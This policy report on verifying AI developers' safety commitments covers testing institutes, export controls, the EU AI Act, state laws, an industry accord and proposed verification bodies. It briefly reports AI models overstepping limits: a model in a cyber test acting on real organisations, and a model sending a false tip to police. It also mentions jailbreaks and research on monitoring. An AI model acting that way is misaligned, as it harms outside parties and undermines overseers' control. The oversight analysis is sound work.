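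Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. As with the plants in Gujarat, an inspector has to know where to look. One who read transcripts at random would almost certainly have missed all four incidents. If each incident appeared in one transcript, even a random sample of a million would have had less than a 1 percent chance of including any of them.

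Expert testers can also lose control of a model. UK AISI deliberately left internet access on while it tested Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills with the usual safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI no longer allows internet access by default in such tests.

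These incidents may not have broken any published safety commitment. But a company that can overlook a break-in for seven months could also overlook a breach of its promises. A penalty can't deter a breach that nobody at the company knows about, though it can give the company a reason to look for one. So this difference mainly supports the management school and the case for technical capacity.

Lawmakers can still encourage companies to search for incidents by choosing what to penalise. If a duty to report starts when the company learns of an incident, Anthropic's delay over the tip was nine days, and a company can avoid being late by never checking its records. Counting from the incident itself makes the delay 81 days and gives companies a reason to search. A rule requiring regular searches would also work, and would be fairer to a company that searched thoroughly but missed something.

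### Whether AI can replace scarce experts

Most people who know how to search these records, or to design a new test when a model has beaten the last one, work for the developers. Factory inspectors could learn their trade from courses and recent practice, but AI inspectors also have to keep up with methods that developers often keep secret. A government can get some of this knowledge by legally requiring engineers to answer questions and explain their records, but it still needs people who know what to ask and can recognise an evasive answer. The concentration of expertise among developers therefore strengthens the case for technical capacity but also makes it harder to build.

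AI might fill some of the gap, since no human team could have read the 9.2 million transcripts that Claude reviewed. It also does well when success is easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner report that AI agents reduced ten measurable faults in models, including deception and flattery. P-Zero Research's *TasteVal* (2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight research problems and measured how much computing power each needed to reach a given score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much per run.

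Verifiers often have to make judgments that are harder to score, such as whether a company's safety tests address the right danger. The closest evidence comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which tested whether models can tell good proposals for AI safety research from bad ones. Experienced researchers scored AI-written proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers felt confident and the scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

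With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so Fable 5 may have done little better than guessing. It was also the top scorer in a group whose scores started at about 41 percent, as Baig and colleagues report, and top scorers have usually had some luck. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests at the time, scored close to chance. The test's design may partly explain the low scores, since Fable 5 scored 69 percent on pairs of proposals that answered different questions. The test also treats the researchers' preferences as correct, so a model with better judgment than theirs would be marked wrong when it disagreed with them.

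The researchers agreed only 53 percent of the time before they talked. Discussing their judgments and dropping the ones they felt less sure of raised that to 68 percent. A government that hires three experts should probably have them debate their judgments with each other before it relies on any of them.

Other studies also suggest that models are better at producing research than at judging it. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, had six models propose experiments based on recent papers, and a panel of AI auditors rated 194 of the 415 proposals sound, valuable and new. But when the models ranked their own proposals, there was no evidence that their first choice was better than whichever one they had written first. Kanke also cites Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, who tested models on 1,099 machine-learning proposals and found them strongly biased toward approval. An AI inspector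 with that bias would pass too many companies, much as Gujarat's auditors did, without even being paid to. And when the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, none met its standard for an employee, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

For now, AI can make a small expert team much more productive but can't replace it. Models are improving quickly, so a staffing plan based on scores from late 2026 might soon be out of date. Better models wouldn't solve the problem of independence, because the strongest ones come from the companies under inspection. Anthropic, for example, used Claude to search its records for misbehaviour by Claude. An outside verifier could repeat the search with a competitor's model if Anthropic shared the transcripts.

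## Who checks AI developers now

No body that checks AI developers today has both strong legal powers and a large expert staff. The British and American governments employ people who know how to test models, but companies are free to ignore them. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department got two of Anthropic's models taken offline within hours, and its testers apparently had little say in the decision. The EU's AI Office comes closest to having both, but it gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only in August.

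### Testing by consent

The Biden administration set up the American counterpart of UK AISI as the AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026, after the president told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

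NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's duties, which include making voluntary agreements with developers, leading unclassified tests for risks such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons, and guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. The list does not include checking whether companies keep their safety commitments, though the tests could produce much of the evidence for such checks.

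Accounts differ on how far the American center lags behind the British one. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts the American center's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says UK AISI has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. The funding ratios differ mainly because Transformer counts half of a $10 million government loan spread over two years, which brings the American budget to $15 million this year. Both ratios imply a British budget of roughly $80–90 million.

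UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. The American team is small but well regarded. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led OpenAI's work on aligning models with human intentions.

Both institutes need the companies' permission to test unreleased models. CAISI signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

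UK AISI's work is easier to trace than CAISI's. Transformer notes that OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 both list several weaknesses that UK AISI found, and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have shared its findings privately, but if so, outsiders can't tell whether the companies acted on them.

Having two institutes lets each check the other's results. In July, CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that UK AISI ran its own set of 70 narrow hacking tests and also found Claude Opus 4.6 to be the closest match to GLM-5.2. Because the institutes share research, their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between unconnected institutes would be, but it is still more than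 most measurements of AI models get.

Government testers can also work quickly. The Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, but with so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from below 1 percent to about 45 percent. The average number of steps is therefore the more useful figure. The testers also found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. They could publish this finding, but neither government could make Moonshot act on it.

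### Who may publish, and who is in charge

In June, White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out an executive order that Trump had signed on 2 June. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among those who gave the instruction, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by Hindustan Times. CAISI went on testing models internally. The White House had also told it to take down the announcement of its May agreements.

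The halt wasn't total, since assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, came out in July. But the developers of those models had made no safety commitments to the US government. Even on Chinese models, the center seems to publish less than before. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on a House committee that studies the Chinese Communist Party, complained in August that the center's latest evaluations no longer covered propaganda and censorship, which the administration's own AI plan had told it to examine.

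The June order (14409) gave the main testing role to other agencies. It asks developers to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release, and it directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of hacking ability. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, points out in a letter that the NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The NSA has some of the best hackers in the world, so the order may well have increased the government's technical capacity. But developers need to hear about weaknesses to fix them. For example, OpenAI repaired GPT-6.2 Astra's second layer of biological safeguards because SecureBio told it what was wrong.

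CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. In April the White House removed the center's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Some officials attributed the removal to the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and since then the director of NIST has also been running the center.

In November, two anonymous former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. If the officials are right, the president's advisers could see an awkward finding before anyone else and press the testers to soften it. A right to publish would protect the center's findings better than informal access to the White House. Some people welcome the closer connection because it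 might bring the center more attention and money. That is possible, since the center's worst problem in June was arguably that decision-makers did not listen to it.

Private evaluators also depend on developers' consent. In October 2026, METR reported that outside researchers with deep access to OpenAI's internal monitoring of its AI agents had found gaps. OpenAI has since widened the monitoring's coverage.

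### The export controls on Anthropic

Export-control law lets the Commerce Department restrict the transfer of sensitive technology abroad, and giving a foreign citizen access to it inside the United States can also count as an export. On 12 June 2026 the department used a rarely used export-control power to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

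The reason was a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) recounts that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about one in Fable 5. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, arguing that a narrow jailbreak did not justify taking the models away from everyone. The administration then imposed the controls.

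CAISI had apparently tested the model only days before, and officials had reportedly briefed Fall on what it could do. Transformer concludes that the tests had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, former AI adviser David Sacks and several others. Its account relies partly on anonymous sources and on other outlets' reporting. Officials may have had classified advice from the NSA, but no agency has published a technical case for the controls.

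One of the government's early demands suggests that officials lacked or ignored technical advice. The White House at first said it would allow the models back only if Anthropic guaranteed that nobody could bypass the safeguards on any of its frontier models. Security experts told WIRED that this might be impossible. A competent tester would have asked what the jailbreak let people do, how much skill it took, and whether other models already on sale could be used to do the same.

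On 26 June the department let about 100 vetted companies, federal agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls completely. By then Anthropic had added a safeguard against the jailbreak and was working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the department "reserves the right to reevaluate" if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments.

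The episode is good evidence that legal power makes a company act. Anthropic had refused a request, but it obeyed an order within hours, and eighteen days later the weakness had a fix. A lawsuit or yearly audit would have been much slower. However, Anthropic might have blocked a narrow jailbreak just as quickly if someone had reported it, as OpenAI did with SecureBio's finding. In that case, the controls achieved little more than a report would have, and legitimate users lost access to the models in the meantime.

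Other developers also probably can't learn much from the controls. The deterrence condition assumes that a company can lower its chance of punishment by keeping its promises, but Anthropic was not accused of breaking one. Dean Ball, the main author of the administration's AI plan, who was about to join OpenAI, said that the government's requirements "change constantly and are always a secret, even to the administration itself". A developer that can't find out what the rule is might improve its safeguards, but it might equally well try to improve its relations with the Treasury instead.

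The controls on Anthropic seem to have influenced OpenAI anyway. In late June the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of vetted American organisations, and it agreed, although it had planned a normal release. Order 14409 explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing of AI models. But the request came two weeks after those controls, and OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that refused.

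The legal basis of the controls remains largely untested. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology firm with developers in Canada, sued the government, but lifting the controls probably left the court little to decide. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), five senators were still asking in August what standards the administration applies, which laws it relies on, what role CAISI has, how officials tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger, and how a company can appeal. They also warned that customers who fear losing access to American models overnight will turn to Chinese ones.

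The administration has kept most details of how it checks AI developers private. It met the leading developers at the White House on 4 August to clear up confusion over the rules for frontier models, but outsiders did not get to see those rules (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). In November it declined to release key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite a September agreement with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

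### Legal powers in Europe

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, much clearer powers than any in American law. The office can demand documents and, if those don't settle the matter, evaluate the model through an API or its source code, with help from independent experts it appoints. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a risk or, in serious cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

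Developers can be fined up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching their duties, refusing access for an evaluation or supplying misleading information. A developer that stalled, as some did with UK AISI in 2024, would risk a fine. Companies can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

The duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the power to fine followed a year later. During that year, the AI Office said it would treat companies that had signed the Code of Practice as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out all of it. Tallberg found a similar sequence effective among EU governments, with help first and penalties only if needed. Developers have until August 2027 to make models that were already on the market in August 2025 comply, but this matters little for frontier models because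 companies have since replaced almost all of the ones from that time.

The AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, including lawyers, economists and administrators. Only some of the staff worked on the safety of the most capable models. The act also provides for a scientific panel, for which the Commission sought 60 independent experts. The panel can formally alert the office if it suspects that a model poses a serious risk. In 2025 the office offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside help with testing for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. That is about a tenth of UK AISI's annual funding, so the office will probably depend on outside experts for some time.

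Borrowing expertise is not necessarily a weakness if the experts are independent of the company they examine. The FAA's experts at Boeing depended on the company, whereas the AI Office can choose and pay its experts itself, and the developer cannot dismiss them.

### The three state laws

In the United States, only states have passed binding safety laws aimed specifically at frontier developers. Their penalties are far smaller than the EU's. The table compares the EU's rules with the laws in California and New York.

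| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who enforces it | The Commission, through the AI Office | The state attorney general | The state attorney general, alongside a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
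| Specialist staff | Part of a staff of over 125, plus outside experts | No dedicated testers | The new office, which has yet to show what it can do |
| In force | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |

For a developer with $40 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European fine would be $1.2 billion. It would take in enough revenue to pay California's maximum in about 13 minutes and New York's in about 40. A state could multiply its penalty by proving many separate violations, and bad publicity would add to the penalty's effect, as it probably did for the paper mills.

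SB 53 applies mainly to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using very large amounts of computing power. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the law bans materially false statements about whether they are doing so. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police would probably not have counted, because nobody was hurt. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

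California has lawyers who can sue but no team that can test a model. The attorney general would have to hire experts case by case to judge whether a company's tests for biological risks satisfied its own safety framework.

The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute could have been the first test of SB 53. OpenAI released the model about five weeks after the law took effect, and the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI broke the law by releasing it without the safeguards in its own framework. The attorney general could have asked a court what the framework required, which would have taken almost no technical skill, but no such case appears to have followed. No developer appears to have paid a fine under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models either, though four months would be a very short time for the Commission to investigate a company, hear its defence and reach a decision.

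New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it to bring it closer to California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident after they conclude that one has happened. California's deadline also runs from when the company knows of an incident, rather than from when it occurs. The new office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules and charge developers for its costs, so it doesn't have to compete for money in the state budget. New York has long supervised banks and insurers this way. The office may struggle to hire people who understand frontier models, since it will be recruiting from the same small pool as UK AISI and the developers.

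Illinois has taken a different approach to the shortage of expertise. Its SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of frontier models, according to Mondaq. California legislators removed a similar requirement from SB 53 before passing it. Compulsory audits mean the state doesn't have to build its own testing team, and the steady demand could help the auditing profession grow. But the state then relies on auditors whose quality it may be unable to judge, as Gujarat did. Auditors would also struggle to keep up, through yearly audits, with a company like Anthropic, which released three generations of its most capable models between June and November 2026.

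### A voluntary accord with deadlines

On 29 September 2026 Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord sets out four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, for example for hacking ability and signs that they are accessing systems they shouldn't. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds. An outside auditor or evaluator independently assesses the same things. Finally, an independent committee of the company's board reads both sets of reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

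The design is familiar from banking and corporate accounting, but the Accord lacks nearly everything that gave those systems force. The National Law Review points out that it imposes no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance. It also doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor, how auditors should test, or whether anyone outside the company will see their reports. The board committee has no set duties if an auditor finds a serious problem. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that the text mostly describes what companies "should" do and suggests that turning the steps into law "may make sense" later.

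Even this was a change for an administration that had been hostile to outside evaluators. Sacks, who attended the signing, had called their assessments "pseudoscience". Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its other leaders include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), so its report is due by about 1 February 2027.

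The Accord had no timetable until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies and agreed on one. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

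Companies write the standards that an auditor would check them against, and they have to hire the auditor a month before those standards are due. An auditor hired that early could help improve the standards, but would then be judging rules it had helped to write.

Anyone can check whether companies meet the Accord's December deadlines without technical expertise, so long as the companies say whom they hired. Meeting the deadlines won't reveal much about the Accord's effect on OpenAI, which arranged its outside assessments in November, or on Anthropic, which had also promised to use independent evaluators before it signed. Meta and Nvidia may be better tests of the Accord's effect. Companies that didn't sign, such as Microsoft and Amazon, have no deadlines.

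The task force has hinted that the government will do some of the checking. One of its vice chairs, Scott Kupor, said in October that it would not "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work", according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He suggested that auditors could report to boards while officials could still verify compliance and take enforcement action. The administration hasn't said who would do the verifying. CAISSI is the obvious candidate, but on its current budget it would struggle to examine six large companies as well as test new models.

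### Suing over a broken promise

A voluntary promise can have legal consequences if a company makes it in public. US law forbids businesses to deceive consumers, and the FTC can act against a company whose conduct contradicts its public statements. The Cato Institute cites this as a reason to think the Accord can be enforced to some extent.

The FTC has enforced privacy and security promises in this way for decades, though no law required companies to make them. In 2020 it accused Zoom of claiming stronger encryption than it actually used. Zoom settled without paying a fine, but had to set up a security program and have an independent assessor review it every two years. A company that breaks such a settlement can face heavy penalties. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating a 2012 order. But the agency usually can't fine a company for a first deception, so the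 company may face little more than supervision.

To win, the FTC has to show that a statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and that it mattered to their choices. xAI's rule on lying models might have met that standard, because it was specific and someone choosing a coding assistant could well care whether it lies. A case based on the Accord would be weaker, because a statement that companies "should" have robust controls is hard to prove false, and few people choose a chatbot because of a board committee. The later deadlines are more definite, but missing one is not deceptive in itself, because the company may have sincerely intended to meet it.

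The FTC also might not want to sue. Its chairman helps lead the task force that negotiated the deadlines, so he would be suing companies that the administration praises for policing themselves. The Cato Institute has the opposite worry, that the government could punish a company too freely. The Accord does not specify what would count as a breach, whether a good audit protects a company, or whether officials might respond with export controls again. Both worries arise because nobody has written down what the government may do.

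Private groups have already taken AI developers to court without waiting for regulators. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, a consumer-rights organisation, and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the plaintiffs want the court to block further development of the most advanced AI models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote warnings by the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

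Public Citizen and its allies are asking a judge to decide that building these models is itself unfair to the public, whatever the companies promised. This goes far beyond enforcing a safety commitment, which would only require the court to compare what a company said with what it did. The leaders' warnings are unusually good evidence because the companies can hardly dismiss their own chief executives as alarmists. But the companies can reply that they described a risk and are working to reduce it. The judge would then have to assess how well their safeguards work, which is the kind of technical dispute that courts handle worst.

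California's unfair competition law also requires private plaintiffs, unlike the state, to show that they lost money or property because of the practice. The state's supreme court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test if it diverted staff time and other resources to counter the practice. That ruling may help Public Citizen. The law lets a judge order a company to stop the practice, but it doesn't allow private plaintiffs to collect damages.

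The suit seems unlikely to halt frontier development completely, but it could still help with verification if it survives the companies' first attempts to have it dismissed. The companies would then normally have to hand over relevant documents, which might include test results and internal arguments over whether a model was safe to release. The West Virginia farmer who sued DuPont got his evidence this way.

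## Proposals for new verification bodies

In the second half of 2026, members of Congress, researchers and AI developers proposed competing designs for bodies that would check safety commitments. Only one small pilot, in Connecticut, has become law. The federal bills may get further from January, when Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. But President Trump could veto any of them, and he has encouraged "self-policing", according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

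### Licensed private verifiers

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield wants governments to create "regulatory markets". A government would choose a goal, such as a low risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon, and license private regulators to pursue it. Developers would have to buy oversight from one of them. Dean Ball's version, "private governance", adds protection from lawsuits for developers that pass review. According to AI Frontiers, a nonprofit called Fathom has turned Ball's idea into model legislation.

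Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* sets out a model in which the government defines the outcomes and competing independent verification organizations (IVOs) check whether AI systems achieve them. Developers join voluntarily to gain customers' trust and a clearer legal position.

The best argument for independent verification organizations (IVOs) is that legislators understand the technology less well than developers do, and that technical rules soon go out of date. An IVO could replace a test as soon as a model beat it, without waiting for a new law. It could also pay engineers more than most governments can.

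The main objection is that developers would choose and pay their IVOs. Supporters reply that the government could revoke the license of an IVO that did poor work. Fathom (2026) wants verifiers to be "accountable for real-world outcomes". But the outcomes that matter most are rare. If a careless IVO had five clients, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, the chance that any of them would cause one within ten years would be only about 5 percent, so the IVO would probably keep its license for a decade. To catch bad IVOs sooner, the government would have to recheck their work.

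Protection from lawsuits makes an IVO's diligence matter even more. Suppose a precaution costs a developer $10 million, and skipping it brings a 2 percent chance of losing a $1 billion lawsuit. The expected loss is $20 million, so the developer takes the precaution. If certification protected the developer completely, the developer would save $10 million by skipping the precaution, provided that its IVO didn't notice or didn't object.

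California's SB 813, which failed this year, would have given developers such a shield if they met standards set by a private organization that the state attorney general had accredited. Under Fathom's own model, the government sets the standards. In spring 2026, Connecticut passed a law that lets its consumer-protection department approve up to five IVOs for a multiyear pilot. Their certification would help a company in court but not shield it entirely. If certification halved the chance that the developer in the example would lose in court, the expected loss would equal the cost of the precaution. Virginia has asked a state commission to study IVOs.

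### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the most detailed federal version in July 2026. Their bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would give larger developers more duties. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor to check its compliance every year. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in such spending would also need a licensed IVO.

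The auditor would check only whether the developer had followed its framework, while the IVO would have to judge whether the framework was good enough.

IVOs would report at least every six months, sending each report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time so the developer couldn't ask for changes first. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it planned to respond, and the IVO another seven to give its opinion of the plan. If new information undermined an earlier finding, the IVO would have to report that within seven days. Yearly audits can become outdated when models change quickly, and these deadlines would address much of that problem.

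Under the bill, a new under secretary at the Commerce Department could also order extra assessments to "reproduce or validate" a finding. These rechecks would be at the under secretary's discretion, and a busy office might order few. In Gujarat's reformed audits, by contrast, rechecks were routine and random.

IVOs would require a developer to take enough precautions that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer could meet this standard without taking every worthwhile precaution. Suppose a model is expected to produce $50 billion in benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model would pass even if the developer skipped another $100 million of testing that would halve the risk. An IVO would also have to estimate a model's benefits, which is a job more for economists than for biologists or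 engineers.

An IVO would lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make. This gives IVOs a good reason to be strict, but it may also tempt them to recommend every precaution they can think of. The bill also protects IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only over death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is probably necessary, since one catastrophe could bankrupt any testing firm, but under this bill a careless IVO would risk losing little besides its license.

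The July bill is weakest in its response to an ordinary bad finding. A developer that denied its IVO access or failed to file its response could be fined up to $1 million a day, but the bill doesn't list ignoring the IVO's recommendations among those offences. If the IVO found an imminent danger, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend the model. For less urgent findings, the government would have little to use except publicity if the developer met its access and filing duties. Fathom, which strongly supports the bill, wants it to give the government ways to make companies close gaps earlier.

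According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order under the emergency power would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the secretary renewed it on a fresh finding. Each order would have to state what the developer must do to get it lifted. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. These rules would have answered most of the questions the five senators asked after the export controls on Anthropic. The bill would also make such orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, although officials could still claim to be using export controls for some other reason.

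Violating an emergency order would carry a fine of up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation would be a crime. The ordinary fine of $1 million a day would be small for a large developer. A company with $40 billion in annual revenue takes in about $110 million a day, and it would have to break the law for more than three years before the ordinary fines reached the EU's maximum.

Critics doubt that the new office could do everything the bill assigns to it. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* objects that the July version provides neither funding nor special hiring powers. ArcaMax reported that the draft Obernolte and Trahan circulated in June authorized $100 million a year for three years and higher pay for technical experts. Defenders see a small office as part of the design. The Foundation for American Innovation praises the bill for using the industry's specialists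 and leaving Commerce to license them and intervene in emergencies. However, officials must be able to judge an IVO's methods to license it sensibly.

The July bill also does little for whistleblowers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes it for giving them no way to report violations. This slightly overstates the problem, because any member of the public could report a critical safety incident confidentially. But *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that an employee who did so could still lose their job, because the sponsors dropped the protections that were in their June draft. Few employees would ignore that risk after the dismissals at OpenAI.

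The most disputed part of the July version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Its sponsors were targeting the laws in California, New York and Illinois. In November Trahan proposed to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that she announced this in a summary on 19 November and had not published the bill text a week later. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, add that the revision expands incident reporting and requires disclosures and audits about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement.

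According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the revised bill still relies on licensed IVOs and lacks binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not signed on to it, so Trahan may have improved the bill but lost the Republican support that gave the first version a chance.

IVOs also would not start work soon. Under the July text, the under secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. The largest developers would then have a year from the first license to hire an IVO. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027 and the office issued the first license three months after finishing the rules, some of these developers might not have an IVO until December 2028.

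### Approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. According to Hashim and colleagues, the bill would require developers to get approval from a new regulator in the Commerce Department before releasing an advanced model, and licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) would do the testing.

Requiring approval before release would shift the burden of proof from the government to the developer. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government must find an imminent catastrophic risk before it can stop a release. If the evidence left officials 70 percent confident that a model was safe, they could probably do nothing. A regulator with the power of approval could hold the model back until the developer supplied better evidence, which matters most when the harm would be irreversible. Schiff also has little faith in voluntary restraint, and argued in *With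 AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that Congress had already let technology companies regulate themselves once, with social media, and failed.

The Center for American Progress argues that the Trump administration's "voluntary" reviews already amount to licensing. If so, developers might prefer a licensing law, because they would at least know the conditions.

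The main objection is that approval can be slow, and that a government could abuse it to punish companies it dislikes. The harm from delay depends on what happens when the regulator misses its deadline. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November, would give the NSA 30 days to review a powerful model before release, with a possible 30-day extension. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

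Suppose reviewers can handle ten models in the time allowed and developers submit fifteen. Five models would reach the public without a full review under Gottheimer's rule, but would have to wait under a rule that requires approval. Requiring approval therefore gives developers a strong reason to want a well-staffed regulator. American drug companies were in that position in 1992, when they supported a law that charged them fees so that the FDA could hire more reviewers. Approvals became much faster, although critics have complained ever since that the agency depends on the industry's money.

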